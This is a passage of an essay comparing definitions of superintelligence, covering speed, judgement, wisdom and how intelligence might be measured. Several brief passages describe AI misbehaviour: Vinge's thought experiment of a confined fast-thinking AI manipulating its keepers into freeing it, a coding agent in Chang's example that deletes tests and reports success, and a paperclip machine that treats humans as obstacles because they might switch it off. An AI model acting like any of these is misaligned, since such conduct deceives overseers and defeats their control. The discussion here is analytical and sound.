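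*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the choice of machine matters little if everyone can agree on a "Schelling point" machine, meaning one that stands out enough for people to settle on it. The argument concerns prediction, where a poor choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent that acts has a harder problem, because it may never try the action that would correct its belief. Agreeing on a machine would still let everyone calculate the same scores, but it wouldn't show that those scores ranked agents correctly.

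Others try to improve the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can alleviate AIXI's problem. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it will probably try the right-hand door eventually. This improves the agent, but the score still depends on the machine.

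Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, say that people often consider the choice irrelevant in the limit but it may matter in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. They also mention restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest". That would remove the absurd environments but make the measure depend on humans again.

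The ranking of A and B reversed because each was better than the other at something. If one system is better at nearly everything anyone would think of testing, only a contrived choice of machine would reverse the order. The measure is therefore more useful for distinguishing a superintelligence from a chess program than for deciding which of two superintelligences is more intelligent.

### Speed, judgement and invention in the score

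Legg and Hutter's measure ignores thinking time because it doesn't count computing resources. The agent and the environment take turns, so nothing in the environment changes while the agent thinks, even if it thinks for a billion years. Legg and Hutter accept that an enormous table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it performed well in enough environments.

Learning speed is measured here in turns, not seconds. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.9 per turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns, the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent does better depends on whether the environment gives most of its rewards early or late.

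Another of Legg and Hutter's examples concerns judgement. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" For the first twelve, anyone who answers yes gets the note. A sensible player has learned to say yes by the thirteenth, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet on the evidence. Since a single result can be a poor guide to judgement, they average results over many environments and expect good bets to succeed overall.

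Whether they do succeed depends on Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. It is about decisions with missing data, where the objection has some force. Suppose a drug trial included only patients under 60. The simplest assumption is that the drug works equally well for older patients, but a careful doctor would consider a range of possible effects before prescribing it to someone aged 80.

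Creativity, like understanding and consciousness, is relevant to Legg and Hutter's purpose only if it helps the agent earn more reward in some environment. They expect it to help a good deal in challenging environments. But an agent that finds a solution by trying every possibility gets the same credit as one that has an original idea, provided both earn the same rewards. Designing an environment to reward creativity doesn't solve this because, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* notes, assuming that such an environment would succeed begs the question.

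### Optimisation power

In essays written in 2008, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target an agent can hit. First rank all the possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences. Then count how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

optimisation power in bits = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

An engineer who finds the best of 1,024 possible bridge designs has achieved 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2^10. Finding the 32nd best design would achieve 5 bits, because 1,024 divided by 32 is 2^5.

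Bits measure how rare a result is, which may have little to do with how valuable it is. If all 1,024 bridges would last between 100 and 101 years, choosing the best one scores 10 bits but achieves very little. The score also depends on which designs are counted. Adding 31,744 bridges that would collapse immediately brings the total to 32,768, and choosing the same best bridge now scores 15 bits. As with the reference machine, someone has to decide how to count the possibilities.

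Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. He included efficiency because natural selection, which has produced eyes and wings, would look highly intelligent if judged by optimisation power alone. Efficiency takes account of the resources used, including time, and natural selection has used a great deal of it. The cross-domain requirement excludes narrow skill, such as that of bees building hives or beavers building dams, whereas a person can learn to build both.

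Skilled problem-solving is more efficient than brute force. Someone who tries 1,024 designs at random and keeps the best can expect about 10 bits of optimisation power. Doubling that to 20 bits by the same method takes about a million tries, roughly a thousand times as many. A designer who reaches 20 bits after only 20 tries is almost certainly doing something better than guessing.

Speed is part of Yudkowsky's definition, whereas Legg and Hutter leave it out. His definition works less well for a machine that is powerful but wasteful. Suppose a computer the size of a city could cure any disease but used as much electricity as a continent. Most people would surely call it superintelligent, even though its efficiency might be poor. Optimisation power matters more than efficiency for predicting what a machine could do to the world, as long as someone can pay for the electricity.

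Good judgement helps an agent choose actions that lead to outcomes it prefers, but foolish preferences don't lower its score, because the score ranks outcomes by those preferences. An agent shows invention by reaching a rare outcome in few tries. In practice, though, an observer has to list the possible outcomes and is most likely to leave out the most inventive ones.

### Prediction and steering

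Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, use a less mathematical version of this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering, which means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A doctor predicts how an infection will develop and steers by choosing a drug. They define a superintelligence as a mind far better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering in which people leave much room for improvement. This still defines "super" by comparison with people, but it excludes tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly.

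*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a precise definition of intelligence isn't necessary. It observes that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees won none. Something real explains the difference even if nobody can define it exactly, just as a forest fire can burn people who know nothing about the chemistry of combustion.

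Defining intelligence as prediction and steering is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine can't be dangerous until someone has defined intelligence. The definition is less useful for deciding whether a particular machine is superintelligent, because it covers an enormous number of tasks and doesn't say how to combine a machine's results on them.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions, including IQ scores, problem-solving and learning efficiency, and arrives at a similar pair of abilities. Chen judges the definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, usefulness to science and simplicity. Defining intelligence as the ability to predict does well on these criteria, but it doesn't explain how an agent benefits from its predictions. For example, a sailor might forecast every storm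 correctly but never bring the boat in. Chen therefore adds a second ability, "gainability", which is the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

The concept of steering is easier to apply to machines than the concept of benefit. An autopilot can bring a ship safely to port without obviously gaining anything, so to apply the concept of benefit, someone would first have to decide what counts as a benefit to an autopilot.

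Neither version has a separate term for speed, but time matters because an answer can come too late to be useful, as when a storm forecast arrives after the storm. Accurate prediction from incomplete evidence is a large part of good judgement, and steering covers the decisions that follow. Invention is one way to steer. For example, a chemist who wants to treat a resistant infection may have to devise a new drug. Under the definition, curing the infection counts as success regardless of how original the idea was.

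### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A chess program plays very well, but its skill may show only how much work went into building it. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can "buy" skill at any known task, either by building in knowledge of it or by supplying unlimited training data.

Chollet's example is a program that stores past situations along with the right action for each. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and takes the same action. With enough examples, the program could master any video game, but no number of examples from one game would make it better prepared for a different one.

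The OpenAI Five system learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found within days ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, probably with abilities that would help them learn other things. Chollet argues that a chess program mostly shows the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it.

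He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking account of its built-in knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met. If two systems start with the same knowledge of an unfamiliar game, and one reaches a given standard after ten games while the other takes ten million, the first is more intelligent.

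This measure can assess efficiency without comparison to humans, but Chollet thinks someone still has to choose the range of tasks. He rejects universal intelligence as a goal because human abilities are specialised. For example, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point.

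Chollet also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The theorem gives all problems equal weight, but Legg and Hutter say their measure doesn't, and Chollet accepts that equal weights don't fit the problems people face. Their disagreement is therefore over whether to weight problems by simplicity or by what matters to people.

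Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition focused only on people isn't general, since people can't do many valuable tasks. Chollet agrees that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The objection matters more for superintelligence than for human-level AI, because a range of tasks that stops at what people can do leaves out much of what a superintelligence might be useful for.

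Chollet's definition would give a low score to a machine that already knows how to cure any disease and settle any legal dispute but learns new skills no faster than a dog. Most people would consider that machine's abilities far beyond human. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) deals with such cases by separating what a system has already learned from how efficiently it learns more. A system that has stopped learning still has some intelligence, even though its learning efficiency is zero. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning.

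Legg and Hutter considered a milder version of this problem, asking whether a child who learns quickly is as intelligent as an adult who knows more. Their measure counts rewards however the agent earns them, so both knowledge and fast learning raise the score. Counting both seems closer to what people mean by superintelligence, though it also lets developers raise the score by giving the agent more knowledge.

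There may be a limit to the skill a system can gain from stored examples. In 2019, Chollet thought that deep-learning systems worked much like a program that looks up stored examples. This is hard to believe of current systems. Genewein and colleagues list recent AI work that includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. No stored example contained those answers. Chollet's definition could still give these systems a low score, however, if they needed an enormous amount of data to learn mathematics.

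Chollet put his definition into practice with ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. _Definitional alignment before capability alignment_ (2026) raises the concern that a measure tied so closely to one kind of puzzle may test aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. _What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (2025) calls both Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's highly subjective, because they treat intelligence as a property of software that acts on the world through an interpreter. The same software can behave differently with a different interpreter, and only its behaviour in the world can succeed or fail.

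Chollet measures efficiency mainly by how little experience a system needs, and he discusses time and computation separately. *A Matter of Time* (2026) combines them by dividing the skill a system gains by the total resources it requires, including data, energy, development and time, so a faster learner scores higher. Judgement helps in Chollet's tests when a system has to act in a situation nobody prepared it for. His definition is also closer to invention than the others because it emphasises unfamiliar tasks. But whoever sets a puzzle usually knows the answer, so a solution may be new only to the system.

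### Where the goals come from

None of these definitions tests whether an agent can choose worthwhile goals. Legg and Hutter's environments supply the rewards, Yudkowsky ranks outcomes by preferences the agent already has, and Chollet's tests specify the tasks. Legg and Hutter keep rewards outside the agent's control because an agent that controlled them could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

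*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI by replacing its reward with a utility function, which assigns a value to each possible course of events. The agent can then pursue a much wider range of goals than a reward signal captures, but it still doesn't choose its utility function.

Suppose a hospital asks two AI systems to reduce the average length of a stay. Both succeed, but one also points out that patients are going home too early and coming back sicker, and suggests a different target. If the reward depends only on the length of stays, that system gets nothing extra for noticing that the target is bad.

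A defender of the Legg–Hutter measure can reply that the hospital chose the wrong reward. If the real goal is healthy patients, replacing a bad target is part of achieving it, and the second system will score higher. This is a good reply for goals that serve some further goal, but it doesn't help with choices between final goals, such as how much the hospital should spend on extending life and how much on relieving pain.

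*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence by correct performance instead of by goals. This works in any domain where someone can specify what counts as correct, such as arithmetic. The hospital's choice between longer life and less pain has no agreed correct answer, so replacing goals with correctness does not resolve that case.

*A Matter of Time* objects that standard tests never require a system to construct its own set of tasks or keep itself going, as living things do. The paper's measure therefore counts new skills only while the system meets some standard of viability. This makes sense for comparing organisms but seems less relevant to superintelligence, since a machine could out-think every living scientist while depending on people to replace its broken parts.

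Scoring the choice of final goals requires a standard for which goals are good, and people disagree about that even when they agree on the facts. Leaving the choice out avoids the dispute, but then a brilliant machine with a pointless aim can get a top score. Bostrom's 1998 requirement of general wisdom arguably excluded such a machine, though he didn't say how to recognise wisdom far above the human level.

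## Speed of thought

Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent can think for a billion years between moves without losing any reward. In practice, people want answers in time to use them, and several writers consider very fast thinking enough to make a mind superintelligent.

### Weak and strong superintelligence

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished faster minds from better ones in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He was answering a proposal to confine a powerful AI and use only what it tells its keepers. Vinge asked readers to imagine being the prisoner, with keepers who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, ten years of thinking for the prisoner would take about five minutes of the keepers' time. Over some subjective years, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to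 lead to freedom.

Vinge used "weakly superhuman" to describe a mind that is human except for its speed. Strong superhumanity meant something more than greater speed, though he found it hard to say what. In *FAQ*, an answer he posted to an email list, Bostrom (1998) distinguished between weak and strong superintelligence. His example of weak superintelligence is an upload, a copy of a human brain that runs on a computer, at a thousand times normal speed. Strong superintelligence is both faster than a human brain and qualitatively better. He warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

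In 2014 Bostrom adopted the terms "speed superintelligence" and "quality superintelligence". A speed superintelligence must be faster than a person by several orders of magnitude. A quality superintelligence must be at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. The new terms are better because the earlier term "weak" doesn't suit a mind that might do a thousand years of work in a day.

The speed requirement changed slightly between the 1998 definition of strong superintelligence and the 2014 definition of quality superintelligence. The first requires a machine to think faster than a person, while the second requires it to be at least as fast. A machine that thought at human speed but far better than anyone alive would therefore meet only the 2014 definition. A machine that thought ten times more slowly than a person would meet neither, even if it solved problems no person ever could. It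 would be strange to deny that such a machine was superintelligent because it took a long time to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence doesn't specify whose intellect the machine has to match. An upload of an ordinary bookkeeper running at 1,000 times human speed could do a year's accounts, or 2,000 hours of work, in two hours. It could use the spare time to study, but might never write better novels than the best novelists or prove harder theorems than the best mathematicians. It could therefore count as a speed superintelligence and still fail Bostrom's general definition, which requires a mind to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains.

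Bostrom estimates that a mind running at 10,000 times human speed could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He adds that it could watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That figure is a bit high, since a one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter to such a mind.

Computer hardware leaves room for such speeds. Bostrom puts a neuron's peak rate at about 200 spikes a second and a modern processor's at about 2 billion cycles a second, which is 10 million times faster. But a processor needs many steps to do one neuron's work. According to *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, it would be surprising if computing whether a neuron fires took well over a thousand transistor switches in a row. With a thousand switches at one processor cycle each, a machine could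 still run about 10,000 times faster than a brain. This is an estimate of what hardware permits, and nobody yet knows how to build such a machine.

### The dog argument

Vinge and Bostrom both explain the stronger kind of superintelligence by asking what would happen if someone sped up a dog. Vinge doubts that a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. The argument has five steps:

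1. If a dog's mind runs faster, it has the same kinds of thoughts sooner.
2. People have some thoughts that a dog's mind could never have at any speed, such as a proof that there is no largest prime number.
3. The difference between a dog's mind and a human mind is therefore not only a difference of speed.
4. Some other possible mind differs from a human mind in the same way.
5. There could therefore be a mind that no human mind would match, however fast it ran.

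The first three steps are hard to dispute. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth, for which dogs provide little evidence. People might have already crossed the last important threshold, beyond which only speed and memory can increase. In 1998 Bostrom reported the conclusion only as something that "some people think".

By 2014 Bostrom had further arguments for the fourth step. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes, although the rest of their thinking is normal, so some abilities depend on specialised circuits in the brain. If one person can lack a talent that others have, there may be useful talents that everyone lacks. Bostrom also thinks the brains of elephants and whales probably have more computing power than human brains, which suggests that the human advantage comes from how our brains are organised. These arguments make the fourth step plausible, but they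 don't show how useful the missing talents would be.

The main objection to the dog argument is that people could work around any missing talent if they had enough time. For example, a person with amusia can still identify a tune slowly, by measuring the pitch of each note and looking for a match in a book of sheet music.

### Could a person think anything, given enough time?

The novelist Greg Egan makes this objection in *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) by comparing minds with computers. He says his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could, as long as it didn't have to respond to events in real time and he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. Both are Turing complete, meaning they can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Egan suspects that something similar is true of every mind that has mastered abstract reasoning. He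 thinks that with "enough patience, and a very large notebook", people could understand whatever billion-year-old aliens had to say.

The physicist David Deutsch gave a more detailed version in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel. Deutsch argues that all the limits of the brain's hardware come down to speed and memory, and that people could add more of both. If aliens had a special organ for grasping some concept, he argues, the organ would still be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could calculate the same signals and feed them to a human brain. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind after intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the dog argument may be right about Vinge's example, a dog's mind, but wrong about Bostrom's, a dog's brain.

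In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Stephen Wolfram says he believes that all systems above a low threshold are computationally equivalent, and agrees that there would be little to discuss if the question were only about computation in general. He still asks what new abilities a brain might have with far more connections than the human brain's roughly 100 trillion.

One reply is that people can carry out a calculation without understanding it. In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, but understands neither the questions nor the answers. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the related complaint that Turing completeness leaves out much of what people mean by understanding.

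Another reply from the same discussion is that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no human has. A notebook helps with storage, but according to Bostrom people can hold only about four or five items in mind at once. Suppose an idea has 50 parts that make sense only together. A person could check all 1,225 pairs, one after another, and never grasp the idea as a whole. Deutsch would presumably recommend an implant to expand memory. Patel doubts that this would be so easy, and even if it were, a machine could still be far above people without implants.

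Understanding a discovery is also different from making it. Bostrom notes that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps of any program by hand, but would presumably never come up with general relativity. More than a fifth of Americans performed at the lowest level in a literacy survey, where people may be unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Patel similarly asked Deutsch whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch answered that most of them lack knowledge and motivation, not brainpower, and could learn the subject if they wanted to enough. He may be right about learning, but the first person to make a discovery has nobody to explain it, whereas Egan's aliens are there to explain themselves.

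"Enough patience" could also mean millions of years. Suppose a superintelligence reaches an idea in one second by performing 10^15 operations. A person with a notebook, performing one operation a second, would need about 32 million years to reach it. A human mind running a million times faster would need about 32 years, so a fast enough mind could reproduce the thoughts of a better one in a reasonable time. In principle, then, Egan and Deutsch may be right that all differences in intelligence come down to speed and memory.

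The required speed-up depends on the task, though, so speed and quality still differ in practice. Suppose one computer sorts a list by a crude method that takes n² steps for n items, and another uses a clever method that takes n × log₂(n) steps. The crude method takes about 15 times as many steps as the clever one for 100 items, and about 50,000 times as many for a million. A computer that runs the crude method a thousand times faster finishes first on short lists but is slower on any list longer than about 14,000 items. If a better mind resembles the clever method, no fixed speed-up will let a human mind keep up with it as problems get harder.

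A mind that is only faster than ours could still be hard to understand. A contributor observes in *Greg Egan and the Incomprehensible* that most people can't understand one Einstein at normal speed, so thousands of Einsteins thinking a thousand times faster would be incomprehensible even though they would be no better in kind. Bostrom writes that a speed superintelligence could eventually build a quality superintelligence, and probably much sooner than people could.

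### Waiting for experiments

A fast mind still has to wait for slower processes in the physical world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *Thinkism* in 2008 that people who expect a superintelligence to solve every technical problem within days confuse intelligence with work. He wrote that no amount of thinking about existing papers would reveal how cells age, because biologists don't have enough data, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulation of a cell might run quickly, but someone would have to test it against real cells, and the tests could run only as fast as the cells' own processes.

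To a mind running at 1,000 times human speed, a one-day experiment seems to last 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years. The effect on a whole project depends on how much of the original time people spent waiting:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

However fast a mind thinks, a project still takes at least as long as the time it spends waiting. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If 10% of a project is waiting, speeding up everything else a thousandfold completes the project only 9.9 times as fast. A ten-year project like this has one year of waiting and nine years of thought and other work. At 1,000 times the speed, those nine years shrink to a little over three days, but the year of waiting remains. Making the mind another thousand times faster would save only about three more days.

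| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

These figures support Kelly's view that a superintelligence wouldn't cure ageing in its first week, but they don't support his advice to relax. Even if 10% of the time is spent waiting for experiments, a decade's progress would take about a year. The share is much lower in some fields, and a mathematical proof needs no laboratory. Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to finish in at most a tenth of the time experts take. The table shows that faster thought alone can't meet this requirement where experts spend at least 10% of a project waiting for experiments.

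*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to shorten the wait for experimental results: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, or choose better ones. A thousand one-day experiments take 2.7 years in sequence. A thousand laboratories could run them all in one day if no experiment depends on another's result. A more intelligent researcher might learn as much from ten experiments as others would from a thousand, which would cut the sequence to ten days.

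Most of this reply is not about speed, since parallel experiments need equipment and choosing the right ten takes judgement. But while a one-day test runs, the fast mind has 2.7 years of its own time to plan the next experiment without lengthening the project. The disagreement with Kelly is therefore largely about how far extra thought can replace extra data.

*Think Twice* gives some evidence that faster thinking can speed up discovery. Ancient civilisations had the materials for hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. Lenses existed at least 2,700 years ago, long before anyone made a microscope. In these cases people seem to have lacked ideas more than equipment, although better glass must have mattered too. A less convincing example is a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information.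 They recognised him because they had seen many pictures of him before, whereas a biologist who wants to know how cells age has no earlier answers to match against the data.

Fast minds would have to wait for one another as well. A message to the far side of the Earth takes at least 0.067 seconds, because it can't travel faster than light. To a mind running at a million times human speed, that would feel like 18.5 hours. Bostrom suggests that very fast minds working together might move into the same building.

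### Three kinds of speed

People use "speed" for at least three quantities. Time per step is how long one mind takes for each step of its thinking. Throughput is how much work a system completes in a given period, across however many copies are running. Time to a correct answer includes the time spent on mistakes, checking and further attempts.

Suppose one mind works at ten times human speed, and ten minds work at normal speed. If they have to write 100 separate reports that would each take a person an hour, the fast mind and the group both finish in ten hours. If the job is a ten-hour proof in which every step depends on the last, the fast mind finishes in one hour, but the group may still need ten. *Superintelligence 5* makes a similar comparison for finding a single fact on the internet, where ten searchers do only slightly better than one. It also notes that a group loses time to communication.

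A faster mind can in principle do anything a group of slower minds can do, but the reverse isn't true. A group may have more varied knowledge, although one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. More computing power can speed up a machine in two ways, which Genewein and colleagues distinguish as extra depth (faster sequential computation) and extra breadth (more computation in parallel).

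Figures for current systems often mix these quantities. Genewein and colleagues say that language models can take in several books in seconds, so they already read as fast as Bostrom's imagined mind, which runs at 10,000 times human speed. But a model that reads this quickly may still take minutes or hours to solve a problem about what it has read. Converting the Bun program's 500,000 lines in under two weeks works out to at least 25 lines a minute, day and night. This figure measures throughput, so it could come from one very fast worker or hundreds of slower ones.

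Many recent models take longer to answer because they reason at length first to do better. Genewein and colleagues expect that more of this reasoning will help produce abilities that no current model has. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on how much effort it takes to check the answers.

Suppose a quick model answers in 10 seconds and is right half the time, while a slower one takes 60 seconds and is right 90% of the time. Each model retries until it is right, with the same chance of success on every attempt. The average time to a correct answer is the time for one attempt, including the check, divided by the chance of success. If a program can check each answer in one second, the quick model averages 22 seconds and the slow one about 68. If a person needs ten minutes to check each answer, the quick model averages about 20 minutes and the slow one about 12.

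Running several copies of the quick model can also help. If ten copies are each wrong about half the time and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in a thousand. However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and someone still has to pick out the right answer. In questions of judgement, such as whether to merge two hospitals, there may be no way to check the answer, so it isn't clear when to stop timing the model.

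### Comparing machines with people who have limited time

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a time-based scale for AI in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). A system is a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI has to recognise objects in pictures and answer trivia questions. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams, diagnose patients and write short articles. The tasks for a one-month AGI include founding a company and making scientific discoveries, and a one-year AGI would beat people at practically everything. Ngo thinks people can almost always divide projects that take longer than a year into shorter parts.

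The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo deliberately leaves aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, so a one-hour AGI could spend a week on a task that takes an expert an hour. The scale measures how much human thought a system can match. The time horizons of the evaluator METR similarly measure the length of tasks rather than the speed of the machine.

The time a person needs to do a task is an imperfect guide to its difficulty. In the discussion below Ngo's proposal, one reader points out that the physicist Edward Witten could answer hard questions about string theory in one second, because he has spent decades on the subject. Ngo replies that it would be unfair to test an AI only on what a particular expert has already studied, and that the study itself belongs under a longer time limit. This is reasonable, but someone then has to decide when a task begins. A one-hour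 surgical operation, for example, might follow ten years of training, and it is a one-hour task only if the training is excluded.

The same reader contrasted two jobs that might each take a person a month. The reader expected AI to manage soon to summarise a 10,000-page book, but expected designing a new kind of laser sensor to be beyond language models. Ngo claims only that one-month tasks will become possible for AI closer together in time than people would otherwise expect, not that they will all become possible at once.

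Ngo extends his definition to superintelligence by adding the number of people. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of n people who work together for time t, and he usually thinks of superintelligence as a (one year, eight billion)-AGI. That is 8 billion person-years of work, or 40,000 times as much as 20,000 experts could do in the ten years that Genewein and colleagues allow. Their standard is still higher for some tasks, such as a project that depends on a five-year experiment, because eight billion people couldn't finish it in one year but 20,000 experts could finish it in ten.

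Ngo's definition sets no time limit for the machine, so one that needed fifty years to outdo one year of human effort would technically be a superintelligence. Ngo expects such cases to be rare. He thinks the hard part is usually being able to do a task at all, and that a system that can do it will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power. Genewein and colleagues exclude the fifty-year machine by giving their ASI less time than the experts.

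## Good judgement

Ngo's scale and Genewein and colleagues' definition both assume that someone can tell whether a machine has outperformed people. This is hard with questions of judgement, because no procedure can settle them. Yet some of the earliest work on measuring intelligence treats judgement as the main thing to measure.

*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) described a series of short tests to show whether a child was intellectually disabled. Binet thought judgement, which he also called "practical sense" and "initiative", was so fundamental that the other faculties mattered little by comparison. Helen Keller, for example, could neither see nor hear but was very intelligent. Binet and his colleagues also observed a girl whose memory was far better than their own, but whom they still classed as intellectually disabled. A language model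 can recall more facts than any person, but on Binet's view this would not be evidence of good judgement.

Binet cared less about how many mistakes a child made than about whether any of them were absurd, and he worded some questions to encourage absurd replies. This is a good way to identify people who lack judgement, but it is less useful for identifying people with extraordinary judgement. Binet's scale also stopped at average intelligence.

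### When a decision counts as a judgement

Six years before he defined the ultraintelligent machine, Good asked whether a machine could judge at all. He saw a logical difficulty in *Could a Machine Make Probability Judgments?* (Good, 1959). If programmers specified exactly how a machine should reach its conclusions, it would be following a rule, and nobody would call the result a judgement.

Good's solution was to train the machine, which he imagined as largely made of randomly connected artificial neurons. When it judged well, its teachers might pour a chemical over it to make the neurons it had just used fire more easily. After enough training, nobody would know how the machine reached its conclusions, so people could fairly say that the judgements were its own. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good wrote more briefly that people tend to say a machine has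 made a judgement when its designers don't fully understand the logic of its decision.

Apart from the chemical, this is quite a good description of how developers train neural networks today. As a definition, though, it depends on what the designers know. Suppose a network decides which patients a hospital should see first, and researchers then work out exactly how it does so. By Good's test, the network is no longer making judgements, although it still puts the same patients first. It seems better to ask whether the problem has a known method of solution, regardless of what anyone knows about the machine.

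Good wrote that if the teachers were careful and didn't teach when "tired or drunk", the machine's judgement might be as good as their best judgement "and much quicker". To develop a mind of its own, the machine would at some stage have to learn directly from its successes and failures instead of from its teachers' opinions.

### Facts, means and aims

People use "judgement" for at least three abilities. The council of a riverside town, for example, has to judge how likely the river is to flood in the next ten years, which is a question of fact. It has to judge whether building a levee or moving the lowest houses would protect people better, which is a question of means. It also has to judge how much to spend on flood protection when the school also needs a new roof, which is a question of aims.

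A council can be good at one part of judgement and bad at another. It might estimate the risk of a flood correctly but build the levee in the wrong place, or it might protect every house but close the school to do so.

These judgements also differ in how easily anyone can check them. In ten years everyone will know whether the river flooded, but nobody will know for certain what would have happened if the town had moved the houses instead. Knowing whether the river flooded also won't prove that the council spent too little on the school.

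Wisdom is judgement about aims, and it includes knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence requires "general wisdom" but does not specify how much of this the term covers.

### Does superintelligence imply wisdom?

Bostrom's own later orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt it. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth into paperclips.

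If wisdom includes choosing worthwhile aims, this machine fails the 1998 definition. But in the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have far more of that skill than any person without being a superintelligence in the 1998 sense, so his two positions are consistent.

One could also treat wisdom as an ability that a machine has but doesn't apply to its own actions. The paperclip machine might give better advice about a failing marriage than any counsellor, if giving advice earned it money for more factories. Whether someone called it wise would depend on whether they judged it by its advice or by what it was doing to the Earth. The 1998 definition lists wisdom among fields in which a mind can perform well, so "wisdom" there arguably means the ability to give good advice.

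*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) distinguishes intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal, from wisdom, which includes judging whether anyone should pursue that goal at all. The paper therefore rejects what it calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would act wisely. According to that thesis, a very intelligent system would consider distant consequences, other people and irreversible losses because all of these affect whether it achieves its goals.

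He gives the example of a coding agent told to clean up a project's repository. It deletes the tests and other inconvenient files, then reports success. Another example is a patient who takes painkillers for a bad back and so stops noticing an injury that keeps getting worse.

A defender of the intelligence-completeness thesis can treat the painkillers and the deletions as bad judgement about means, because both defeat a further aim, as the hospital's target for shorter stays does. These cases therefore don't show that wisdom is separate from intelligence.

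The paperclip machine is a much harder case for the thesis. It would plan centuries ahead and avoid irreversible mistakes. It would also think carefully about people, but only as obstacles, since they might switch it off. Extra intelligence would make it better at all of this without giving it a reason to want anything else. Chang relies on this argument too, though someone who thinks great intelligence brings good aims will deny the orthogonality thesis.

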